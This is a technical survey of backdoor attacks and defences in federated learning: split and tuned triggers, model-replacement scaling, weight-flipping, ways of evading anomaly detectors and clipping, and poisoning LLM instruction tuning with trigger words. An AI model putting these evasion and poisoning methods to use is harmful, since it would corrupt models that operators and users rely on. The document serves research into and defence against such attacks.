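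Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors in their November 2026 audit and found none that compared a split trigger with the full trigger delivered by the same attackers. They added this control by having all four attacking clients train on the full trigger. Comparing it with a single attacker using the full trigger isolates the effect of adding attackers, while comparing it with four attackers using the split trigger isolates the effect of splitting.

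The audit comprised 875 training runs. Most had 100 clients, with 10 selected at random per round, and the attackers did not rescale their updates. Each comparison used the same data and the same sequence of selected clients, and Lian and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds. In the main experiment, the attack lasted 200 rounds, enough for about 20 malicious updates from one attacker or 80 from four. Average attack success rates at the end were:

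| Dataset and network | One attacker, full trigger | Four attackers, full trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5% | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
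| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% |

Adding attackers helped the attack in every configuration and with every seed. The average gain across the audit ranged from 7.5 percentage points, where a single attacker already did nearly as well as possible, to 83.4 points, where 14 attackers were used instead of one.

Splitting the trigger does very badly in two rows of the table, largely because of tuning. Lian and colleagues had chosen the number of local training passes to suit the full trigger, and two passes were often too few for the small convolutional networks to learn a split one. When each version used its best setting, which was six passes for both, the split trigger's success rate was higher by 1.7 points on MNIST and 0.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Wherever both versions had the same tuning budget, splitting changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

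This may also help explain why DBA did so poorly in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. A split trigger puts fewer altered pixels in each training image, so it may need more local training than a benchmark with uniform settings allows.

Whether splitting the trigger helped depended on where the pieces were. To measure persistence, the audit compared the split and full triggers 100 rounds after the last malicious update. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the full one in DBA's original layout, where the bars sit a few pixels apart. It was 3.8 points ahead with the bars eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points ahead with one bar in each corner of the image. The corner layout also favoured splitting with VGG-11, on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, and on German traffic signs.

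Lian and colleagues added the layout experiments after seeing the main results and describe them as exploratory. Moving the bars to the corners changes both their spacing and their position, so the cause of the advantage is still unclear. They did not retest the corner layout on the small convolutional networks with more local training, where the split trigger was about 63 points behind.

The audit also found that individual pieces of a DBA trigger can work alone, contrary to the usual view that the trigger works only as a whole. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically reached 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone succeeded at least 80% of the time. An attacker could therefore use a single piece when attacking. None of 15 published papers that used DBA as a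 baseline reported whether individual pieces still worked under the defence or attack they were studying.

The audit's tests of the server rules contradicted the claim of stealth. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust reduced the full trigger's success rate to 9–28% and the split trigger's to 3–9%. (FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes on a small clean dataset.) In the corner layout, however, the split trigger was harder to remove after training. When Lian and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, the corner-split backdoor kept a success rate of 58%, compared with 35% for the full trigger in the same layout.

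### Tuning the trigger to the model

DBA and similar attacks use fixed trigger patterns, but an attacker can also optimize the trigger. The attacker holds the model's weights constant and uses gradient descent, which normally changes the weights, to change the trigger's pixels until the model gives the target label. The client then trains on images with the tuned trigger, so the model and trigger adapt to each other.

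Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, found that in early versions of this idea, triggers tuned on the attackers' local models worked almost perfectly there but often failed on the global model after averaging. One earlier attack, F3BA (Fang and Chen), immediately reached 100% success on the local model but less than 20% on the global model in the first few rounds. Zhang and colleagues blame this partly on distance penalties, which keep the local model close to the current global model and limit the strength of the backdoor.

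An attacker cannot predict the next global model exactly, because that depends on other clients' data and on the server's defences. A3FL prepares for an unfavourable case instead:

1. The attacker copies the current global model.
2. It trains the copy to give correct labels to triggered images, as if the server knew the trigger and were trying to remove the backdoor.
3. It adjusts the trigger to fool both the global model and the copy.
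4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then trains the local model on data of which 25% carry the finished trigger.

The last step uses the same settings as an honest client, so A3FL does not have to alter the training program or the update, but it does need to read the global model. Shejwalkar and colleagues had set this combination aside as impractical, but A3FL shows how much an attacker could gain from merely reading the model.

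Zhang and colleagues tested A3FL on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them selected at random each round. The attack ran during the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, so a single malicious client would have taken part about ten times. Under norm clipping, A3FL with one malicious client had a success rate of 99.75%, compared with 13.9% for the best of four rival attacks, which included DBA. Across 12 ways of combining updates, A3FL lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.28 percentage points.

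Tuning the trigger on the current global model seems to be the main reason for this result, rather than the simulated removal in step 2. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the simulated removal in the loss from 0, which switches it off, to 1, and the success rate under norm clipping changed by only about half a percentage point. The simulated removal may matter more under stronger defences or after the attack has ended.

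Tuned triggers also make backdoors harder to distinguish from adversarial examples, because a pattern that the attacker has tuned to fool the global model may fool it to some extent before any poisoned update arrives. Comparing the same trigger's success rates on the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one would show how much the poisoning adds.

*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a different trigger for every image. A small neural network, the generator, takes an image and produces a faint pattern to lay over it, with a cap on how much any pixel may change. In the first phase, the attacker submits honest updates while training the generator to fool the attacker's local model. Once the generator succeeds often enough, the attacker moves to the second phase and trains the local model on clean and triggered images with equal weight, which corresponds to λ = 1. The attacker gradually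 lowers the cap from 0.3 to 0.05, so the pattern becomes harder for a person to notice, and occasionally retrains the generator as the global model changes.

One malicious client took part every ten rounds, in a system with 200 clients and 10 per round. Under federated averaging, IBA reached a success rate of 87% on CIFAR-10, 99% on MNIST and 94% on Tiny ImageNet. The corresponding rates without an attack were 9.5%, 9.3% and 0.6%. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the attack with and without projection, which allows a direct check of what staying close to the global model contributes. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

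| Server rule | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.6% | 83.8% |
| Norm clipping | 95.1% | 98.7% |
| RFA | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| FoolsGold | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 63.9% | 65.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.5% | 97.2% |
| Krum | 27.1% | 50.3% |

(FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. The robust learning rate adjusts the server's step for each weight according to how far clients agree on the direction of change.)

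Projection made a large difference only under Krum and Multi-Krum, which select updates by distance. On MNIST, it raised the attack's success rate under Krum from 14% to 87%. This pattern agrees with the edge-case experiments. Smaller differences in the table may not mean much, since the attack did better under norm clipping than with no defence, for no obvious reason.

A more recent attack, CoBA (2025), lets several malicious clients share one tuned trigger. The clients optimise the trigger together with their local models, using penalties that limit how far each model drifts from the global one and control how much the malicious models differ from each other. Lian and colleagues tested CoBA against 15 defences and reported more than 60% success 100 rounds after the attack ended. By default, however, the attacker controls 20 of 100 clients. With 10 clients selected at random each round,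 about 90% of rounds would include at least one malicious client.

*Beyond Corner Patches* introduces SABLE, an attack whose trigger is a realistic change to the scene, such as sunglasses on a face. A natural trigger like this is harder to tune because the attacker makes it with an image-editing model and cannot use gradients to improve it, so SABLE adjusts the loss instead. Besides the clean, triggered and distance terms, the loss includes a term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the same face with and without sunglasses. SABLE also restricts changes to the weights that matter most on clean data, which is a form of weight editing.

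In the test, eight clients trained a hair-colour classifier, with all eight taking part in every round. Two of them trained it to classify the hair of anyone in sunglasses as black. With plain averaging on a ResNet-18 network, SABLE's attack success rate was 81%, against 77% for ordinary training on triggered data. Under Multi-Krum, the difference was much larger, with success rates of 85% and 52%, but SABLE's clean accuracy was 80% against 90%, a drop the operator might notice. On traffic signs under Multi-Krum, SABLE's success rate was 98% against 63%, and its clean accuracy was 92% against 97%. These comparisons tested SABLE's additions together, so the gains cannot be credited to the distance penalty alone.

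### Fine-tuning language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a large language model to follow instructions without pooling their documents. Exchanging billions of weights would take a lot of bandwidth, so clients usually use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights frozen. Each client trains and uploads only two small added matrices per adapted layer. According to *FedGraph* (2026), the effect of backdoor attacks in this setting is still underexplored.

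*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies an attack that relies only on data poisoning, with no malicious clients. The attacker plants poisoned examples in public or crowdsourced datasets, and honest clients download them and train normally.

Ten clients fine-tuned two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, on question-answering data for 100 rounds. The attacker inserted a trigger into the question, either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "tq". When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread over all clients, the success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. The ordinary word worked about as well as the meaningless strings. The success rate exceeded 70% with 2% of the data poisoned, and levelled off near 95% when 6% or more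 was poisoned.

The attack's success rate fell below 1% when one of the ten clients had 10% poisoned data and the others had none. With four such clients, it was above 60%. If the clients held equal amounts of data, these cases correspond to poisoning 1% and 4% of all examples. Poisoning 2% of the data, spread over every client, therefore did at least as much damage as poisoning 4% concentrated in four clients.

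Zhao and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Each client that trains on poisoned data produces an update with a component in roughly the same "backdoor direction". Averaging preserves a component that all updates share but shrinks one that appears in only one of ten updates to a tenth of its size.

The under-1% figure is not an upper limit for a malicious client, because the affected client in this experiment was honest and only 10% of its data was poisoned. A client controlled by the attacker could poison a much higher proportion, change the training settings, or choose which update to upload, all of which *FedGraph* lists among the attacker's options.

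Zhao and colleagues' results are more mixed than their abstract, which concludes that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against widely distributed poison. Krum and FreqFed, which analyses the frequency components of updates, kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both failed once affected clients were the majority, because a typical update then contained the backdoor. A third method, FoundationFL, did not stop the success rate from rising even when fewer than half of the clients were affected.

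A defence against this kind of poisoning may have to examine the data instead of the updates. In *ProtegoFed* (2026), each client summarises the features of its local examples, and the clients combine these summaries into shared information for defending against poisoned data. One client's data may not be enough on its own. Such a method suits honest clients with contaminated data, but a malicious client could keep its poisoned examples.

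### Attacker shares and participation in the simulations

The experiments differ greatly in how often malicious or poisoned updates reach the server. The last column below gives their average share of all updates.

| Experiment | Clients | Selected per round | Malicious or poisoned clients | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, defence tests on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10 | One, every ten rounds | 1% |
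| Nguyen and colleagues (IBA) | 200 | 10 | One, every ten rounds | 1% |
| Lian and colleagues, main experiment | 100 | 10 | 1 or 4, at random | 1% or 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues (A3FL) | 100 | 10 | 1 to 20, at random | 1% to 20% |
| CoBA | 100 | 10 | 20, at random | 20% |
| *Beyond Corner Patches* | 8 | 8 | 2, every round | 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 1 to 10, every round | 10% to 100% |

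In a consortium of eight hospitals, two members could conceivably be dishonest, and every member might well take part in every round. The experiments give good evidence that training on triggered data can plant a backdoor in such systems without rescaling.

These experiments provide much weaker evidence about federated learning on phones. The lowest share of malicious clients in the table is 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Fixed schedules also favor the attacker. A single attacker among 200 clients takes part every ten rounds on a fixed schedule, but random selection would choose it only once every 20 rounds on average.

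Wang and colleagues also tried less frequent attacks, down to one every hundred rounds, or 0.1% of all updates with ten clients per round. The backdoor took longer to establish, but the attack still succeeded if training continued long enough. However, each malicious update made up about a tenth of its round, while a single update in the Japanese keyboard training made up one part in 6,500.

The Reddit task, with 80,000 clients, comes closest to a phone network. Wang and colleagues give the number selected per round as 100 in one place and 10 in another, so the dilution is uncertain by a factor of ten. Even 100 is far below 6,500, so it is still untested whether unscaled updates from 0.01% of phones could plant a backdoor in a system of that size.

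## Rescaling the malicious update

Averaging dilutes each client's update, but an attacker who controls the client's software can cancel this effect by scaling up the malicious update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the attack in 2018 and named it model replacement because the attacker's model can take the place of the global model in a single round.

### Deriving the factor

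Suppose the server selects n clients and the last of them, client n, is malicious. The attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants the next global model to equal X. Putting X on the left of the averaging rule gives:

X = G_t + (η/N) × (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n)

The attacker controls only u_n, and solves for it:

u_n = (N/η) × (X − G_t) − (u_1 + … + u_(n−1))

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the second bracket. Close to convergence, however, they mostly cancel out, so the attacker treats their sum as zero and submits:

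u_n = γ × (X − G_t), with γ = N/η

The client sends the local model G_t + γ(X − G_t). With 100 clients and η = 1, γ is 100.

The table shows how different scaling factors affect a single weight that is 0.50 in the global model and 0.53 in the attacker's model, assuming the honest updates cancel exactly.

| Factor γ | Weight in the submitted model | Weight in the next global model | Distance moved towards X |
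|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.5003 | 1% |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.506 | 20% |
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.515 | 50% |
| 100 | 3.50 | 0.53 | 100% |
| 200 | 6.50 | 0.56 | 200% |

In practice the honest updates do not cancel exactly, and the next global model is X plus η/N times their sum. In the CIFAR-10 task, each of the nine honest updates is multiplied by 1/100, so the remainder is only 9% of the size of an average honest update, even if they all agree. In the word-prediction task, 99 honest updates are multiplied by the same factor, so the remainder is 99% of their average. The attack on word prediction therefore depends much more on the honest updates cancelling.

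If the server replaces the global model with the average of the clients' models, then η = N/n and γ equals n, the number of clients selected in the round. If it also weights clients by their number of examples, γ becomes D/d_i, the round's total number of examples divided by the attacker's own, so an attacker that claims a larger dataset needs a smaller factor.

Wang and colleagues object that replacement requires a nearly converged model and near-perfect knowledge of quantities such as the number of users and the size of their datasets. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know N and η can raise the factor a little each round and test the resulting global model on triggered inputs. This only works if the attacker takes part repeatedly. The factor doesn't have to be exact, though. In the word-prediction task, where full replacement required γ = 100, the attack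 success rate was high even with smaller factors, and much larger ones did not ruin the model's clean accuracy.

Overshooting can be more harmful when several attackers cause it. If three clients in the same round each submit a full replacement, the model moves three times as far as intended. Lachnit and Karame found that this very often led to exploding gradients, which grow until training breaks down. They therefore divided the scaling factor by the number of malicious clients active in the round, which requires those clients to know about each other.

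### The 2018 experiments

The first experiments used plain averaging, with no limit on the length of an update. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried three semantic backdoors, each making the model classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of vertically striped walls. The attacker mixed these images into its normal training data and trained for six passes instead of the usual two, but at a lower learning rate, so that X stayed close to the global model.

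In the Reddit task, each of about 80,000 users was a client. The attacker chose a sentence opening, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and a word to follow it, such as "delicious". The attacker then added this sentence to the ends of ordinary training sequences and computed the training loss only on the last word. The model therefore learned to predict one word in one context and otherwise changed little.

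A single malicious submission immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% in both tasks without affecting clean accuracy, but the success rate declined over the following rounds. Data poisoning with a single unscaled update did not introduce the backdoor. The image test was narrow, because only three images of each kind were held out from training and the 1,000 test inputs were rotated and cropped versions of those three. It shows that the backdoor survived averaging, but it is weak evidence of how the model would treat new photographs of green cars.

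The attack could also inject several backdoors at once. When the attacker trained on ten trigger sentences, the global model reached at least 90% backdoor accuracy on each, and its clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An artificial pixel pattern also worked as a trigger, but the attacker had to include 20,000 clean images in training. With fewer, the model classified most inputs as birds. When the attacker used only data poisoning with the same pattern, backdoor accuracy stayed at the 10% baseline.

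For repeated attacks, Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients and averaged the attack success rate over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement by 1% of clients (a single client) succeeded as often as data poisoning by 20%. On Reddit, replacement by 0.01% of clients, or about eight, was enough for an average success rate of 50%. The preprint is inconsistent about how many clients data poisoning needed for a similar effect, giving 2.5% (which would be about 2,000) in one passage and 400 clients in another. By either figure, data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many clients as replacement.

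If the server picks 100 of 80,000 clients per round, an attacker who controls eight of them will have one selected about once every 100 rounds. The comparison therefore favours an attack that needs to take part only once. Data poisoning does better when an attacker takes part regularly and chooses inputs that honest clients rarely hold, as the edge-case experiments showed.

### Boosting the malicious part of an update

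Later in 2018, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues described a similar attack, which they had developed independently, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Their attacker wanted the model to misclassify one particular image, a sandal from the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST, as a sneaker, and used no trigger pattern. Ten clients with similar data took part in every round, and one of them was malicious.

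In their basic method, explicit boosting, the malicious client trains only on the mislabelled image. It then multiplies its update by 1/w, where w is the weight the server gives that client's updates. With ten equally weighted clients, w is 0.1 and the factor is 10. After three rounds, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still learned to classify other clothing well.

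Boosting worked from the start of training, when updates from honest clients are large and do not cancel out. Bhagoji and colleagues consider model replacement ineffective at this stage because it multiplies everything the client has learned, not only the malicious part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, report that replacement works in any round, but better near convergence.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried to correct for the honest updates, which the derivation of model replacement sets to zero. The malicious client estimated these updates from how the global model had changed since its last turn, then started training from the point where it expected the honest clients to move the model. In round 2, this raised the global model's confidence in the wrong label from 63% to 82%. Subtracting the estimate from the finished update instead did not help and interfered with convergence.

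Data poisoning did not make the global model learn the wrong label in the same setting, even with 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal image in the malicious client's training data. This test is stricter than most backdoor experiments because the attacker had one image instead of a pattern that recurs across many, and training lasted at most 40 rounds.

### Evading anomaly detection

A server that can see individual updates can easily spot one scaled up a hundredfold. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore proposed two ways to disguise the update used in model replacement.

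Train-and-scale is for detectors that check only the length of an update. The attacker trains X without restrictions and then chooses the largest factor that the detector allows:

γ = S / (length of X − G_t)

Here S is the length of the longest update that the detector accepts. If S is 10 and the difference between X and G_t has length 0.25, the attacker can multiply that difference by 40. In a system where full replacement requires a factor of 100, this moves the global model 40% of the way to X.

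If the server keeps S secret, an attacker with several clients can estimate it by sending longer and longer updates from one client until the server bans it. Alternatively, the attacker can train some ordinary models and measure the lengths of their updates. S must be near the top of this range for the detector to accept most honest clients.

Constrain-and-scale is for detectors that look at more than length. The attacker includes the detector's criterion in the training loss:

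loss = a × (error on clean and triggered data) + (1 − a) × (anomaly score)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attacker gives the backdoor relative to the disguise. The anomaly score can be any measure that the attacker can compute. For example, a server might check whether each submitted model, treated as a vector, points in the same direction as the current global model, in which case the attacker can use 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them as the score. After training, the attacker scales the update as before. In the experiments, constrain-and-scale had higher attack success than train-and-scale against this check, while train-and-scale did better against simple limits on the update's length.

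Comparing the directions of updates does not reveal the attack, because scaling leaves the direction unchanged. Honest updates in the word-prediction task were almost at right angles to each other, so the malicious one did not stand out.

A server could instead test the accuracy of each submitted model and reject those that score poorly. On CIFAR-10, it would have rejected models from many honest clients. Over 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 participants submitted at least one model with only 10% accuracy, although the global model was 91% accurate. Their data covered the categories too unevenly for their local models to do well on all of them.

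Bhagoji and colleagues found accuracy checks harder to pass, probably because their honest clients had similar data. Explicit boosting alone produced a model far less accurate than the global model. They first added clean data and a distance penalty to the attacker's loss, and boosted only the malicious term. The resulting update passed an accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

The final version of the attack, alternating minimisation, trains for the backdoor and for stealth in separate steps. In each pass over the data, the attacker takes a step towards the wrong label and multiplies that step by the boosting factor. The attacker then takes ten steps that restore clean accuracy and bring the update closer to what honest clients send. The resulting updates passed both accuracy and distance checks in almost every round.

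Bhagoji and colleagues used a boosting factor of only 2 against Krum, which does not average updates, and Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. When the server instead took the median of each weight, an unboosted update made the model misclassify the sandal with about 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

### Norm clipping as a reply

Norm clipping removes the advantage of sending a very long update without requiring the server to identify the attacker. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered clipping with added noise but judged that it would reduce accuracy too much. In their test on Reddit, the attack remained effective when the attacker held at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. Clipping bounds low enough or noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's clean accuracy.

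Sun and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2019. They used handwritten digits from EMNIST, with 3,383 writers as clients and 30 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' sevens as ones. The main test had 30 target writers, with about 300 images in total. Honest clients also held some of the targeted sevens with correct labels, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiments only the attacker had training images with the backdoor feature.

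*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) describes an experiment in which one malicious client took part in every round. Limiting the length of updates to 3 reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 5%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Most honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit hardly affected them.

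The arithmetic of rescaling explains why such a loose bound can work. The server moved all the way to the average of 30 clients with roughly equal amounts of data, so full replacement required a factor of about 30. To stay within the bound after multiplying by 30, the attacker had to find a backdoored model within a much smaller distance of the global model:

| Clipping bound | Greatest length before boosting |
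|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.33 |

Suppose an attacker ignores the bound and trains a model at distance 2 from G_t. Boosting lengthens the update to 60, and the server clips it to 3. After averaging, this update moves the global model by 0.1, or 5% of the way to the attacker's model. For comparison, 29 honest updates of length 2 in unrelated directions would together move it by about 0.36. The attacker still has some influence after clipping, but not enough to replace the model in one round.

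Sun and colleagues had their attacker train with projection, a better strategy than this. A bound of 3 was still sufficient, but a bound of 5 was not. At the bound of 5, adding a little Gaussian noise (0.025) to each weight weakened the attack further, again with little effect on clean accuracy.

Without any defence, attacking in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of clients being malicious, worked much better than attacking in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33%. Sun and colleagues concluded that success fell off below 1%, but this threshold is only approximate because it lies between the two shares they compared. The attack also became less successful as the backdoor was made more varied by raising the number of target writers from 10 to 50.

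### Attacks that stay within the bound

Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with edge-case backdoors, which passed clipping when the attacker used projection. In one version, the attacker then scaled the resulting update up to the clipping bound. Under clipping, this scaling cannot replace the global model and only ensures that the update has the maximum allowed norm.

Sun and colleagues' attacker had already trained inside the bound, so projection alone cannot explain why Wang and colleagues had more success. The choice of backdoor probably explains much of the difference, because the honest clients in Wang and colleagues' experiment had no correctly labelled Swedish sevens that could undo the damage. Both groups used EMNIST with the same numbers of clients, and Wang and colleagues' attacker took part only once every ten rounds, the frequency at which Sun and colleagues had found attacks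 weak.

Weak noise also failed to stop the attack. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that stronger noise could stop the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on the whole test set. Accuracy fell more on Southwest planes, the unusual images that the attacker had targeted, than on the original CIFAR-10 images.

Colluding clients can also get around a limit on the length of each client's update. If z clients submit updates of length S in the same direction, the updates add up to length zS. With a bound of 3 in Sun and colleagues' setting, one malicious client can move the model by 0.1 per round, and five could move it by 0.5. In the Reddit task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that five malicious clients among the 100 in a round could reach 50% attack success with updates that looked normal in length. But random selection would put five malicious clients in the same round only if the attacker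 controlled a substantial share of all clients.

### Later tests of clipping and noise

Naseri and colleagues repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment with 2,400 clients and extended it to three other datasets. They used different backdoors: a single white pixel in the corner of a digit, red cars that the model should call cats, sentences about London with a chosen ending, and tweets containing "I feel great" that it should classify as negative. One attacker took part in every round. The attack success rates after 300 rounds were:

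| Task | Clients per round | Clipping bound | No defence | Clipping | Clipping and weak noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 24 | 5 | 88% | 37% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Reddit, three sentences | about 10 | 10 | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% |
| Sentiment140 | about 99 | 15 | 95% | 43% | 35% |

A tighter bound of 3 reduced the rate on EMNIST to 7%, consistent with the original result. Clipping barely changed clean accuracy in any of the four tasks. The defence was much weaker on Reddit, where the backdoor still worked most of the time and the added noise lowered clean accuracy from 20% to 17%. The sentences about London may have been easy to plant with a small update, because a language model can store an unusual phrase in weights that few other clients change.

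The 2018 experiments also showed that the required length of the update depends on the backdoor. With a scaling factor of 80, an update that taught the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" had a length of 53. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer word "palatable" increased the length to 90, while the more common "amazing" reduced it to 37. Changing "is" to "tastes" while keeping "delicious" reduced it to 27. An attacker willing to use any of several sentences can therefore pick one whose update fits within the bound, so a defence that stops one backdoor may let another through.

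Clipping was also less effective against more attackers. When half of 100 clients were malicious and all took part in every round, it cut attack success from 98% to 47% on EMNIST and from 85% to 68% on CIFAR-10. It now also noticeably reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 86% to 78%.

Naseri and colleagues got stronger protection by adding enough noise to give a formal privacy guarantee. With one attacker per round, this lowered attack success to about 6% on EMNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 78% on both, from 92% and 84% under attack with no defence. None of these tests represents a rare attacker, because one malicious client per round corresponds to about 1% of all clients in the Sentiment140 task and 10% in the CIFAR-10 and Reddit tasks.

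### Clipping under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation leaves clipping to the clients, and a malicious client can skip it. Naseri and colleagues ran a test in which attackers skipped a similar step. Honest clients added privacy noise during their own training, the attackers did not, and the backdoor became more successful than with no defence.

The range proofs that Sun and colleagues suggested would close this gap, because the server could refuse any update without a valid proof of its length. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which include range proofs, as an efficient way to implement norm clipping.

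Such a proof prevents a client from submitting an update scaled up a hundredfold, but it does not show that the client trained honestly, so a backdoored update of the permitted length would still pass. Secure aggregation can therefore enforce clipping, and the remaining question is how much an attacker can do within the bound.

### Rescaling in recent work

*Hammer and Anvil* tested an attacker who scales every malicious update to exactly the clipping threshold. One such client defeated clipping at any threshold that still let the model learn properly. A very small threshold would have stopped the attack, but with a large loss of clean accuracy. This result is much more pessimistic than that of Sun and colleagues, whose bound of 3 barely reduced clean accuracy.

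A defender has to choose the threshold without knowing what backdoor to expect. In their 2026 audit, Lian and colleagues set the clipping bound and the noise level separately for each dataset and model, based on clean accuracy after 300 rounds. This is reasonable because an operator can measure clean accuracy but not the success of an unknown attack. However, it doesn't guarantee the bound will be tight enough to stop the easiest backdoors.

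Scaling can also defeat some rules designed to resist outliers. One such rule, the median of means, divides clients into groups, computes a representative update for each group, and takes the median of the representatives for each weight. In *Hammer and Anvil*, malicious clients scaled up their updates enough to dominate their groups, whose representatives then shifted the median in the attacker's direction.

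Recent studies still use model replacement. *CARVY-FL* treats a backdoor combined with replacement as the main threat its defence must withstand. Dao and colleagues include a single-shot version in their benchmark, in which all the malicious clients, 10% of the total, take part in the same round after the model has converged. This makes the attack easy to measure, but random selection would rarely put all the malicious clients in one round.

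*Bypassing Krum* (2026) compares its new attack with two older ones, uniform scaling and constrain-and-scale. In the new attack, the attackers adapt their training to how Krum and Multi-Krum select updates, using simulated updates as a reference for what the server will accept. Uniform scaling is poorly suited to these rules because it moves the malicious update away from the others, and Krum favors updates close to the others.

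Other attackers avoid large updates. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor* (2025) presents MIGO, which introduces the backdoor gradually so that malicious updates are hard to tell from honest ones. Across five datasets, it achieved attack success rates above 90% while preserving performance on the main task. It also evaded ten defences and outperformed four other attack strategies in most configurations.

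*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice than repeated backdoored updates, because repeated updates do not require privileged access to the training process. Full replacement is still a serious threat to a server that averages updates without limiting their length. If the server clips updates, an attacker can still rescale one up to the bound, but has to plant the backdoor over several rounds or choose a backdoor that needs only a small change to the model.

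## Editing weights directly

A server can respond to rescaling by limiting or comparing the lengths of updates. Weight editing is less conspicuous because the attacker places the backdoor in a small part of the model and tries to keep the rest close to what an honest client would send. Some attacks edit individual weights throughout the network, and others edit a few whole layers.

### Flipping the signs of selected weights

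In Fang and Chen's Focused Flip Federated Backdoor Attack (F3BA), a malicious client carries out three steps when the server selects it.

It first scores every weight:

score = (current value − value in the last global model the client received) × current value

The score comes from a method for pruning networks. If a model starts with all its weights at zero, the ones that matter have to move away from zero. The score is positive for a weight that is still moving away and negative for one that is moving back. In each layer, the client takes the lowest-scoring weights, typically 1%, as candidates for editing. In the main experiments, Fang and Chen used 1% for convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and 0.1% for fully connected layers. The scores are random in the first round because there is no earlier model to compare with.

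In the second step, the client changes the signs of the candidates but keeps their sizes. A filter multiplies its weights by the values beneath it and adds up the products, so the sum is larger when the signs of weights and values agree. In the first layer, the client resizes the trigger to fit the filter and gives each candidate the sign of the trigger at the same position. Later layers do not receive the trigger directly, so the client runs a small batch of images through the network with and without the trigger and matches the candidates' signs to the changes in the previous layer's outputs. This takes very little time because it needs no gradients.

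The third step is ordinary local training on clean and triggered images, with a penalty for distance from the global model. This training links the network's reaction to the trigger with the target label and softens the abrupt changes that the flips leave in the update. Flipping before training worked better than flipping afterwards, especially on Tiny-ImageNet.

### An example with four weights

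Consider an invented filter with four weights, two of which the client may edit.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last model received | 0.78 | −0.06 | 0.04 | −0.57 |
| Current value | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.60 |
| Change | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Score | 0.016 | −0.0005 | −0.0003 | 0.018 |
| Trigger | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Value after flipping | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.60 |

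The middle two weights have the lowest scores, and both have the opposite sign to the trigger, so the client flips them. The filter's response to the trigger rises:

before: 0.80 − 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.60 = 1.32

after: 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.60 = 1.48

For an input of (1, 1, 1, 1), which lacks the trigger, the response rises only from 0.18 to 0.22. The edit therefore mainly affects triggered inputs. One filter's gain is small, so the attack relies on many such gains across filters and layers.

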